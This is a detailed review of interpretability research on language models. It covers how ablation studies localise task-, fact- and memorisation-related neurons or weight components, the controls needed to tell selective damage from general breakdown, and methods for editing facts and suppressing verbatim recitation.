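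Han and colleagues conclude that modular organisation may be a general property of intelligent systems. They suggest that it arises because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. Saving energy by activating fewer neurons is one explanation for specialised regions in the brain, but a language model's training doesn't penalise active neurons. Their argument for a general property resembles the one that bats and birds evolved wings separately because both needed to fly. However, language models are less independent of the brain than bats are of birds, because the models learn from text that people wrote.

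### Studies that find less separation

Hanna and colleagues chose their ten tasks to compare two kinds of language ability. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of language right, as in verb agreement. Functional competence means using language to do something else, such as reason or recall a fact. If formal competence had its own network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap strongly with one another and weakly with functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit.

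The difference from Han and colleagues' result may come mainly from the size of the sets. Hanna and colleagues enlarged each circuit until it preserved at least 85% of the model's performance, which added many parts with small effects. When Han and colleagues expanded their sets to the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of 1.4, which is close to the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11. The comparison is rough because Hanna and colleagues counted connections instead of neurons and used smaller models, but it suggests that only the most influential parts are clearly separate.

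Hanna and colleagues found a clearer separation between formal and functional tasks when they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, as in the 2024 study of GPT-2 small. On a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance, the median score was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different types. Formal circuits are thus somewhat interchangeable even though they contain different connections, but a typical circuit restores little of another task's performance.

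In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to select the units whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Zeroing these units harmed language performance, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues object that a few units in a language model have activations up to twenty times larger than others in their layer. Selecting for large activation differences is likely to pick these outliers, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. The damage might therefore come from losing the outliers rather than a language network.

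Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a larger set of stories to look for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want or intend. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out, so Tom has a false belief about where they are. A matched control story describes an out-of-date printed bus timetable, which involves false information but no one's beliefs. In 20 models, the researchers zeroed the units whose activation differed most between the two kinds of story, at most 1% of the total, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of units whose activation differed least.

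The ablations lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks and on pragmatic tasks, such as understanding irony, more than the control ablation did. They caused no clear loss on two general language tests. But scores fell similarly on entity tracking, where the model must remember which object is in which box, so the effect may not be specific to social reasoning. Following the story about Tom also requires remembering where the keys are, and some of the units may track objects rather than beliefs.

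The evidence for selectivity is also weaker than the separate tests suggest. The loss on pragmatic tasks was not reliably larger than on the general language tests, and only three of the eight ways of selecting units did more damage than their controls. Han and colleagues' battery has no entity tracking task of this kind, so their social neurons might fail the same check.

### When the whole model breaks down

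These comparisons assume that the ablated model can still process text. If it can't, it fails every task, including the target task. Hanna and colleagues raise this problem for work by Zhihao Zhang and others (2024), who identified a "core linguistic region" by zeroing parameters but did not check whether the damage was limited to language.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity to predict brain scans of people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. When they set the 1% of parameters that ranked highest for all three languages to zero, prediction accuracy fell by about 60%.

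The same ablation raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of only about 150,000. The ablated model did much worse than that, so its activity could hardly have predicted anything well. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also compared the ablation with random ones, which shows that the chosen parameters matter, but not whether they matter for language in particular. Their ablations for single languages are more informative, because the model kept working and the loss was greatest for speakers of the matching language.

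Studies that imitate aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, face the same difficulty. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) located units linked to Broca's aphasia (halting speech) and to Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense), and damaged the highest-ranked ones, up to 2% of all units. The models' scores on a clinical language test fell further than after damage to the same number of random units. This comparison controls for the number of units but not for their general importance, since damaging units that every task needs would also lower the score more than random damage. In the ordinary transformer they tested, the curves for the two types converged as the damage grew, as they would in a general breakdown.

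In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers accounted for breakdown by training a classifier to recognise several kinds of aphasic speech and, as a separate class, "model scrambles" such as endless repetition and stray brackets. They then searched for attention heads whose removal made a model's answer look aphasic but not scrambled. They found such heads in 54 of 66 combinations of model, prompt and target.

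Models whose answers resembled Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia on the search prompt showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Their language was damaged more generally, and their median score on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The search had found heads that changed one answer in a particular way, not heads responsible for grammar or meaning. Han and colleagues avoid this mistake by always measuring the damage on a different task from the one used to choose the neurons.

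### Matching lesions by overall performance

Cui and colleagues propose two further controls but did not carry them out. The first is graded damage, the remedy for resource artefacts described earlier. The second is to compare ablations that remove different parameters but harm overall language modelling equally.

To illustrate the second control with invented numbers, suppose that removing 1,000 located language neurons raises perplexity from 7 to 10, while removing 1,000 random neurons raises it only to 7.1. The researcher enlarges the random set until removing it also raises perplexity to 10, which might take 30,000 neurons, and then compares the losses on particular tasks. If removing the located set lowers scores by 30 points on grammar and 2 on arithmetic, while removing the enlarged random set lowers each by 9, the located neurons have a particular role in grammar. If removing either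 set lowers both scores by 9 points, removing the located neurons merely does more general damage per neuron.

The measure used for matching must not favor either task. Perplexity on ordinary text depends heavily on grammar, so matching on it may hide part of a grammatical deficit or require a very large lesion elsewhere. A researcher could match on several measures in turn to see whether the conclusion holds.

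Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a comparison in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed parts of the attention or MLP weights in five models of about a billion parameters, then used another language model to check the output for 21 symptoms of aphasia. MLP damage led more often to vague or off-topic answers, while attention damage affected fluency more. The difference was small, but it remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so it does not simply reflect more damage in one group. However, they note that the two groups of lesions were still not perfectly matched in how much they impaired the models.

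General breakdown cannot explain Han and colleagues' main result, because the model lost little accuracy outside the domain after a typical ablation, which would be impossible if it could no longer process text. Breakdown is a more serious concern for the larger sets, where accuracy on tasks in other domains fell by 16.6 points. A comparison matched for performance would be most useful there.

### Six tasks and forty-six tasks

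Li and Subramani agree with Han and colleagues that small sets of neurons can be selective across tasks with different content. Their studies covered models from under 3 billion to 123 billion parameters and used different versions of attribution patching. The two ARC tests also fit the pattern of domains, because their neuron circuits overlapped much more than those of any other pair in the six-task study.

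The two headline figures are similar in size but measure different things. Li and Subramani's specificity gap for neurons, between 27 and 29 points, compares a task's own circuit with those of other tasks. Han and colleagues' 23-point gap compares the average damage from removing related tasks' neurons with the average damage from removing unrelated tasks' neurons. The designs could be combined by including each task's loss from removing its own neurons in the 46-task comparison, which would show whether any neurons are specific to one task within a domain.

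Li and Subramani measured how many neurons recur from one prompt to the next and found that few do. Han and colleagues instead added up each neuron's scores over all of a task's prompts, which gives one list per task but hides variation between prompts. Neurons that matter only for particular prompts may be missing from that list, which could be another reason why silencing the top 0.1% reduced accuracy so little.

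Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to a task. One explanation is that a single block serves several unrelated tasks. Han and colleagues' results support this explanation, since neurons for all four domains lie in the same layers. However, Han and colleagues did not test the finding itself, because they did not remove whole heads or blocks.

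## Deleting single facts and memorised passages

Han and colleagues could disable much of formal reasoning with little harm to grammar, but removing the neurons for one reasoning task also damaged the others. A single fact, such as the capital of Ireland, or a single memorised passage is a much narrower target than a task. Researchers have tried to delete both by switching off a small number of neurons. This usually weakens the target, but sparing the facts and passages closest to it is much harder.

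### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind 27,738 facts in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. The researchers used about nine differently worded prompts per fact, each with a blank for the answer.

For each prompt, they scored BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons with integrated gradients. They raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured at each step how fast the probability of the right answer was changing, and computed

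score = normal activation × average gradient over the 20 steps

For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, then discarded those that met this threshold on too few of the fact's prompts. The second step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording instead of the fact. About four neurons per fact remained.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by 1.5%. The 29% is a relative change, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and might still be the model's first choice.

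This experiment measured the effect on the target fact only, but the overlap between facts' neurons suggests which other facts might also have been affected. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Removing the neurons located for Ireland's capital would therefore often remove one also located for France's.

Dai and colleagues measured the damage to other facts when they erased whole relations. For each of four relations, they zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across its facts.

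| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 38 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage is selective, but BERT had little to erase in two of the four cases. A perplexity of 1,450 means that the right answer typically had a probability of 1 in 1,450, so BERT predicted few birthplaces correctly even before the erasure. Citizenship, which it predicted best, was damaged least. The comparison also lacks a random control.

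### What the neurons respond to

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They found one BERT neuron that mattered for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less probable. The grammar neurons were about as few as the fact neurons and lay in the same upper layers.

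Niu and colleagues suggest that the model may therefore handle grammar and facts with the same mechanism. Location alone doesn't show this, because Han and colleagues' language and reasoning neurons also lie in the same layers but have separate effects.

Their objection about the size of the effect is stronger. Suppressing the located neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of test sentences. They also cite an evaluation by other researchers in which overwriting facts through knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These neurons contribute to the answer, but they are too small a part of the mechanism for removing them to delete the answer.

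The neurons also follow patterns that are not rules of grammar. Suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less probable, although "scattered rioting" is correct English. "Scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, so the neuron may reflect which words tend to occur together. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

### Passages written into known weights

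Nobody knows where a model stores a fact such as Ireland's capital, so a method's list of weights can't be checked against a known answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this problem by writing new text into weights they had chosen.

They took 156 sentences that define things which became well known in 2021, such as a coronavirus variant, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons at random and trained only the output weights of those neurons, until the model could recite the sentence from its first token. Each sentence had its own copy of the model and its own random set. A localisation method then had to find the altered neurons, and its score was

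recall = altered neurons found ÷ all altered neurons

Chang and colleagues compared five methods of locating neurons. Activations ranks neurons by how active they are, Zero-Out removes them one at a time, and a third method uses Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They multiply each neuron's activation by an adjustable number, train these numbers to be as small as possible while the model can still recite the passage, and select the neurons whose numbers stay high.

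Each method could select up to 0.5% of the neurons, five times as many as the researchers had altered. Hard Concrete found between 68% and 94% of the altered neurons, depending on the model, and integrated gradients found between 30% and 85%. A random selection would find 0.5%. Even a perfect method might miss some, because training may have left some of the weights the researchers chose almost unchanged.

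Recall was lower in a version of the test that altered 1% of neurons. Chang and colleagues suggest that a sentence confined to fewer neurons is easier to find. Ordinary training does not confine a passage to a chosen set of neurons, so success on this benchmark does not show that naturally memorised passages are equally easy to locate.

### Deleting passages learned in training

Their other benchmark uses passages that the models had already memorised, including Bible verses, poems, computer code and postal addresses. For each passage, the researchers located 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest and set them to zero. They then measured accuracy on the target passage and on the other memorised passages. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true text before each one. The table shows the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points,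 after removing 0.5% of neurons.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: target | GPT-2 XL: other passages | Pythia-6.9B: target | Pythia-6.9B: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

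Removing the neurons selected by any of the five methods harmed recall of the target passage far more than recall of the other passages, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Perplexity on general text rose only slightly, by at most 0.17 in GPT-2 XL and 0.58 in Pythia-6.9B.

Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which Slimming and Hard Concrete erase more of the target passage, while integrated gradients does less damage to other passages. Part of this difference reflects how much damage each method does overall. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the score on the target by 29.2 points and on the other passages by 3.8. Removing 0.5% with integrated gradients lowered them by 32.3 and 4.9 points, so the two methods are about equally selective when they do similar damage to the target. In the same comparison on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia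 model, integrated gradients was more selective, lowering the score on the other passages by 2.1 points against 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

A method can preserve other knowledge simply because it has little effect on the model. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares methods for finding knowledge neurons in models that handle images and text. The method that preserved other knowledge best was less effective at suppressing the target, which suggests that the neurons it selected were not closely tied to any particular knowledge.

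As in the studies of whole tasks, larger removals were less selective. When Chang and colleagues removed five times as many neurons from Pythia-6.9B with Hard Concrete, the loss on the target doubled but the loss on other passages almost quadrupled.

The averages also don't show which passages were affected. Removing the neurons for one postal address from GPT-2 XL caused large losses on other addresses, and removing those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible affected the others. The method may have failed to find the neurons specific to one passage, or the model may use the same neurons for several. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous quotations from different works, so GPT-2 may have learned some of these passages together. Shared neurons make it harder to delete a single address, but they could make it easier to remove many memorised passages at once.

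Zero-Out tests each neuron directly, but it did not produce the best deletions. As in the name circuit, the effects of removing parts one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. Slimming and Hard Concrete probably do better because they adjust all the neurons together.

The researchers also removed the same total number of neurons from one layer instead of across 47 layers. This erased much less of the target, except in the first layer tested, where it damaged every passage. The memory of a passage therefore seems to be spread over many layers.

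Even with the best method, the model still predicted many of the target passage's tokens correctly. A model could guess some of them without memorising the passage, because the test supplies the true text before each token. Testing a model that never saw the passage would show how much guessing contributes, and retraining the ablated model would show how much of the memory had survived.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing changes it

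To support a claim about where a fact is stored, researchers often edit the weights there and check that the answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

They located the facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at one token, and computed

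tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) ÷ (original probability − probability with noise)

A value near 1 means that the restored outputs carry almost all the information needed for the answer.

ROME edits a fact by changing one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If a fact is best edited where it is stored, edits should succeed most at layers with a large tracing effect. In layer 6, the usual layer to edit in the model tested, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

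ROME's effectiveness only partly explains these figures. ROME achieved at least 96% of the maximum possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the relationship was also weak when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing the right answer. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

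An edit can work far from where the fact is stored because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 4 to the logit for "Seattle". If an edit at layer 6 causes the model to add 10 to the logit for "Rome", the model outputs "Rome", even though the weights that produced "Seattle" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Facts may also be stored more than once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that transformers can represent the same information in many components and can use different ones for different inputs.

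A successful edit therefore identifies a place where the answer can be changed, which may not be where the model stores it. This matters less for ablation, because zeroing a part does not train it to produce a new answer. If zeroing a part harms recall of one fact much more than zeroing random parts does, the part probably contributed to that fact. However, it may not be the best place to edit. Hase and colleagues also located facts by zeroing representations, and the results predicted editing success no better.

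Their erasure experiments also differ from ablation, because they trained the weights to make the right answer less probable. Training can do this by adding a signal against "Seattle" without removing the stored fact.

### Single facts or shared patterns

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, go further and conclude that individual facts cannot be localised. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword each prompt four times, and used Dai and colleagues' scoring method to locate neurons in GPT-J for each of the five versions. The sets of neurons for two versions of the same fact overlapped by only 27.5% or 37.3% (the paper gives both figures).

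They also found that zeroing the located neurons lowered the probability of the right answer in 72% of cases, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it in 83%.

These results do not justify such a strong conclusion. The method located about 15 neurons per prompt out of hundreds of thousands, so two random sets of that size would share almost none. Dai and colleagues also expected different prompts to give different lists, so they kept only the neurons that recurred. The ablation test measures how often the probability fell, but not by how much. Ablating random neurons might cause a tiny fall in most cases, while ablating located neurons causes a large fall in slightly fewer. The low overlap does show that neurons located with a single prompt should not be treated as the place where a fact is stored.

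Huang and colleagues argue that patterns shared by many examples can be localised. When they averaged each neuron's scores over a set of school mathematics problems and kept the extreme ones, the overlap rate was 96.4%. But an average over many prompts is more stable than a score from one prompt, regardless of what the neurons do. To compare facts with capabilities fairly, a researcher would have to average the scores for each fact over a similar number of rewordings.

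Another of their experiments gives better evidence of shared patterns. They wrote 1,000 sums in two forms, one asking for the answer and the other for Python code. The neurons located for the two forms of the same sum overlapped by 15.6%, while 7.3% were common to all 1,000 requests for an answer and 8.6% to all 1,000 requests for code. A neuron is much less likely to recur across a thousand prompts than across two, so these smaller figures are evidence that the model uses some of the same neurons for requests of the same kind.

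*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* also provides independent evidence that capabilities can be localised. It reports that four capabilities depended strongly on a few attention heads in six models, and that this dependence was stronger in the larger models. Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

### Removing a country or a relation

A fact may be hard to delete on its own because the model assembles it from reusable parts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*).

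For each prompt, the researchers selected the five most active features at every token in each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features that were active on more than 1% of tokens in general text. They ablated each resulting group of linked features, then selected by hand the groups that seemed to represent a country, a word or a relation.

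When the prompt asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Removing the China group made other capitals the most probable answers, led by Madrid at 39%. Removing the group for capitals lowered "Beijing" to 6.4%, behind "the" and "China". The researchers extracted the same China group from prompts about the capital and from prompts about the currency. Zeroing it while amplifying another country's group usually made the model answer for that country. Such replacements succeeded in 96% of tests.

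Deng and colleagues then tested the model on facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words, and changes to 8 verbs, such as forming the past tense. The model got every item right before ablation. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, in per cent.

| Groups removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| For country facts | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| For word translation | 100 | 83 | 100 |
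| For verb forms | 73 | 64 | 63 |

The groups for country facts and translation appear selective, but the groups for verb forms do not. Removing the verb-form groups harmed the other two tasks almost as much as it harmed other verb prompts, and the cause is unclear without a random control.

The score of 100% for country facts doesn't show that the ablation removed only one fact, because the researchers left out test items that overlapped with the ablated pair. After removing the groups for China and for capitals, they apparently counted a question about Nigeria's currency but not one about China's currency or Nigeria's capital. If one group serves every fact about China and another serves every capital, the omitted questions are the ones the model should get wrong. The ablation probably disables all facts about a country or all facts of one type, such as capitals, rather than a single fact.

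### Choosing the neighbouring facts

A researcher who wants to delete "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" from a model needs several kinds of test prompt. After a clean deletion, the model should fail on some of them and still answer the others correctly.

| Test prompt | Connection to the deleted fact | After a clean deletion |
|---|---|---|
| "Ireland's capital city is" | Paraphrase | Fails |
| "Dublin is the capital of" | Same fact reversed | Fails |
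| "The currency of Ireland is" | Same subject | Works |
| "The capital of France is" | Same relation | Works |
| "Trinity College is in the city of" | Same answer | Works |

Paraphrased and reversed prompts help check whether a fact is gone or only one way of expressing it. Niu and colleagues used the editing method ROME to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". In another edit, they replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person who treats a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The editing method is not necessarily at fault, because the model may store these statements separately. However, a test with only the original wording would have missed the unchanged answers.

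The choice of prompts that the model should still answer correctly matters just as much. CounterFact, a widely used set of 21,919 false statements for testing edits, includes prompts about other subjects with the same relation and true answer. For an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, it includes a prompt about the mother tongue of Montesquieu, which was also French. These prompts test closely related facts, but they never mention the edited subject.

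*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made the test harder by placing the edited statement before each question. The prompt now states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model then has to give Montesquieu's. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer introduced by the edit.

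| Editing method | Ordinary prompts | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Limited fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT, which edits several layers | 82% | 40% |

The added statement misleads even the unedited model, so the edited models should be compared with the unedited model's score of 63%. On this basis, ROME lowers the score by 4 points on ordinary prompts but by 30 on the harder ones. The ranking also changes, since MEMIT looks almost harmless on ordinary prompts but does worse than fine-tuning on the harder ones.

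The score covers only two possible answers, so it misses changes in the probability of other words. For example, after an edit that made the model place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre also made "Vatican" more probable. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore measured how much each edit changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. For ROME in GPT-J, the change was about five times larger when the edited statement came before the prompt.

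An ablation does not insert a new answer, so it should not cause this error. But it can also look selective if the test uses only distant neighbours.

Neighbours also cannot serve as a check if the model never knew them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) tested the intact Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions used to check for side effects of edits, and the model agreed with the reference answer on only about a third. On the rest, a score based on the reference answers cannot show whether the model has lost what it originally knew. A better test would use only the neighbours that the intact model answers correctly.

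## Removing verbatim recitation and losing arithmetic with it

The methods in the previous section require a researcher to know which passage to delete, but a large model may recite thousands that nobody has listed. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for something that memorised passages have in common in the weights and removed it in one edit. The edited model stopped reciting most passages, including ones not used to develop the edit. It also lost between a quarter and a third of its score on most of the mathematics tests.

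### Curvature for one text and for many

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. If we move the weights slightly away from their trained values, the loss usually rises, quickly for some combinations of changes and slowly for others. Each combination is a direction, and its curvature describes how quickly the loss rises:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

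Earlier researchers found very high curvature in the loss on a single memorised example. Exact recitation depends on precise weights, so a small change in the wrong direction ruins it. Merullo and colleagues instead average the curvature over many texts, and memorisation is then associated with low curvature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model uses one direction for grammar and another for reciting a poem. The grammar direction has a curvature of 2 on each of 1,000 texts. The poem direction has a curvature of 500 on the poem and zero on the other 999 texts. The averages are 2 and 0.5, so the poem direction is much sharper on the poem but flatter on average.

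Few texts therefore depend on a direction with low average curvature. The model may use such a direction to recite a memorised passage, but it may also use it for a skill that most texts don't require, or not use it at all.

### The edit step by step

A full table of curvatures for a matrix with a million weights would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use a standard approximation, K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables. They edit each weight matrix W as follows.

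1. They run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. At each token they record the vector *a* that enters the matrix, and the gradient *g*, the rate at which the loss changes with each number that leaves it.
2. They multiply every entry of *a* by every other entry and average the products over all tokens, which gives a covariance matrix A. The same calculation with *g* gives a matrix G.
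3. They compute the eigenvectors of both matrices. An eigenvector of A with a large eigenvalue is a pattern that many inputs contain strongly. An eigenvector of G with a large eigenvalue is a change in the output that often affects the loss.
4. They rewrite W as a sum of terms, one for every pair of an output eigenvector u and an input eigenvector v. The coefficient of a pair is C = uᵀWv, and its term is C × uvᵀ.
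5. They compute each pair's curvature mass, which is the eigenvalue of u times the eigenvalue of v. They keep the pairs with the largest masses until these make up a chosen share of the total, set the other coefficients to zero, and add up what remains.

Each term in step 4 is a weight component, a matrix of the same size as W that responds to one input pattern and writes one output pattern. The edit therefore zero-ablates weight components instead of neurons or heads.

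As a small example, suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The table lists the four curvature masses.

| | Input eigenvalue 3 | Input eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output eigenvalue 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Output eigenvalue 1 | 3 | 1 |

An edit that keeps 60% of the mass can delete most of the components. Here the total mass is 20, so the pair with mass 12 is enough, and the edit deletes the other three.

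The masses do not depend on the coefficients. Suppose the pair with mass 12 has a coefficient of 2 and the pair with mass 4 has a coefficient of 5. By the formula above, deleting the first pair would raise the loss by about 24, and deleting the second would raise it by about 50. The edit keeps the first pair, even though deleting it would raise the loss less. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the aim is to keep directions that many texts use, whatever their coefficients. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the method on a smaller model, proposes multiplying each mass by the squared coefficient. If the other two coefficients were 1 and 3, this rule would keep only the pair with mass 4. The project has code for comparing the rules but gives no results.

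### Recitation before and after

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They collected 1,000 training passages that the model recites exactly, meaning that when given 64 tokens of the passage, it produces the next 48 without an error. They used half of these passages to choose the layers and the threshold, and the other half to test the edit. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

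The best settings kept 60% of the curvature mass in layers 23 to 25 of 32. In each MLP block, the researchers edited the two matrices that read from the residual stream (OLMo has two, unlike the simpler blocks described earlier). The table compares the result with two other methods.

| Method | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
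| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular-value pruning | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Exact recitation is easy to disrupt, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a failure. A model that got each token right 93% of the time would recite only about 3% of the passages. However, only 8.8% of the edited model's continuations matched the original in at least three quarters of their tokens, so most had more than a few wrong tokens. One early error can also cause later ones.

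Some of the memory also survived. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring them back.

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith et al., 2024) introduces BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask that switches individual weights on or off. The training aims to raise the loss on a forget set of memorised passages and keep it low on a retain set of ordinary text.

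Sakarvadia and colleagues showed why the retain set matters, using small transformers trained on number sequences. The models had learned to repeat one number after a trigger that appeared in some sequences. A mask trained without the retain set reduced this repetition from 99.5% to 1.1% of cases, but accuracy on normal sequences fell from 97.0% to 61.6%. With the retain set, the repetition disappeared and accuracy was 96.8%. In Pythia-6.9B, BalancedSubnet reduced recitation from 89.3% to 6.5% of passages and raised perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7.

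On OLMo, BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation of training passages outside its forget set but left 60% of the quotations intact. It also tended to replace a recited passage with nonsense, often repeating the word "measure", while the curvature edit usually produced readable text. However, BalancedSubnet changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens less, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.91 for the curvature edit on a scale where 1 means no change.

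Singular-value pruning is the more troubling comparison for the curvature explanation. It also splits a matrix into a sum of components, but ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies their input patterns, which requires no text. The researchers deleted half of the components from one matrix in layer 21 and 0.5% from the other two. The results were almost the same as with the curvature edit. But in the 1-billion-parameter model the curvature edit did better, leaving 27.7% of quotations, compared with 39.6% for singular-value pruning.

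Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings partly agree because a matrix may amplify the patterns that are common in its input. They did not delete randomly chosen components for comparison, so we can't tell how much recitation deleting a similar number at random would have stopped.

### Mislabelled images

The clearest evidence that the edit separates memorised from general knowledge comes from image models. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a training set, then trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on it. No rule predicts a random label, so the model can only memorise it.

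They then edited the first and last MLP blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature mass. The share of mislabelled images to which the model gave their false labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share it classified correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, nearly halfway to the 77.2% of a model trained without false labels. General damage to the model would probably not improve accuracy on new images.

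Singular-value pruning removed the false labels equally well but restored fewer true ones (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%. Ranking by curvature therefore worked better, although the cruder ranking by singular value achieved much of the same effect.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, independently found the same effect in a smaller image classifier, using each layer's exact curvature instead of the K-FAC approximation. Their network had memorised 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, no threshold separated the two kinds of image.

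In another network, trained with some false labels, the separation also depended on which images were used to compute the curvature. In one late layer it was clear when only correctly labelled images were used, and weaker when mislabelled ones were included. Whether a direction is flat therefore depends on the data used to measure it. This matters for arithmetic too, because a sample with few sums will make the directions for sums look flat.

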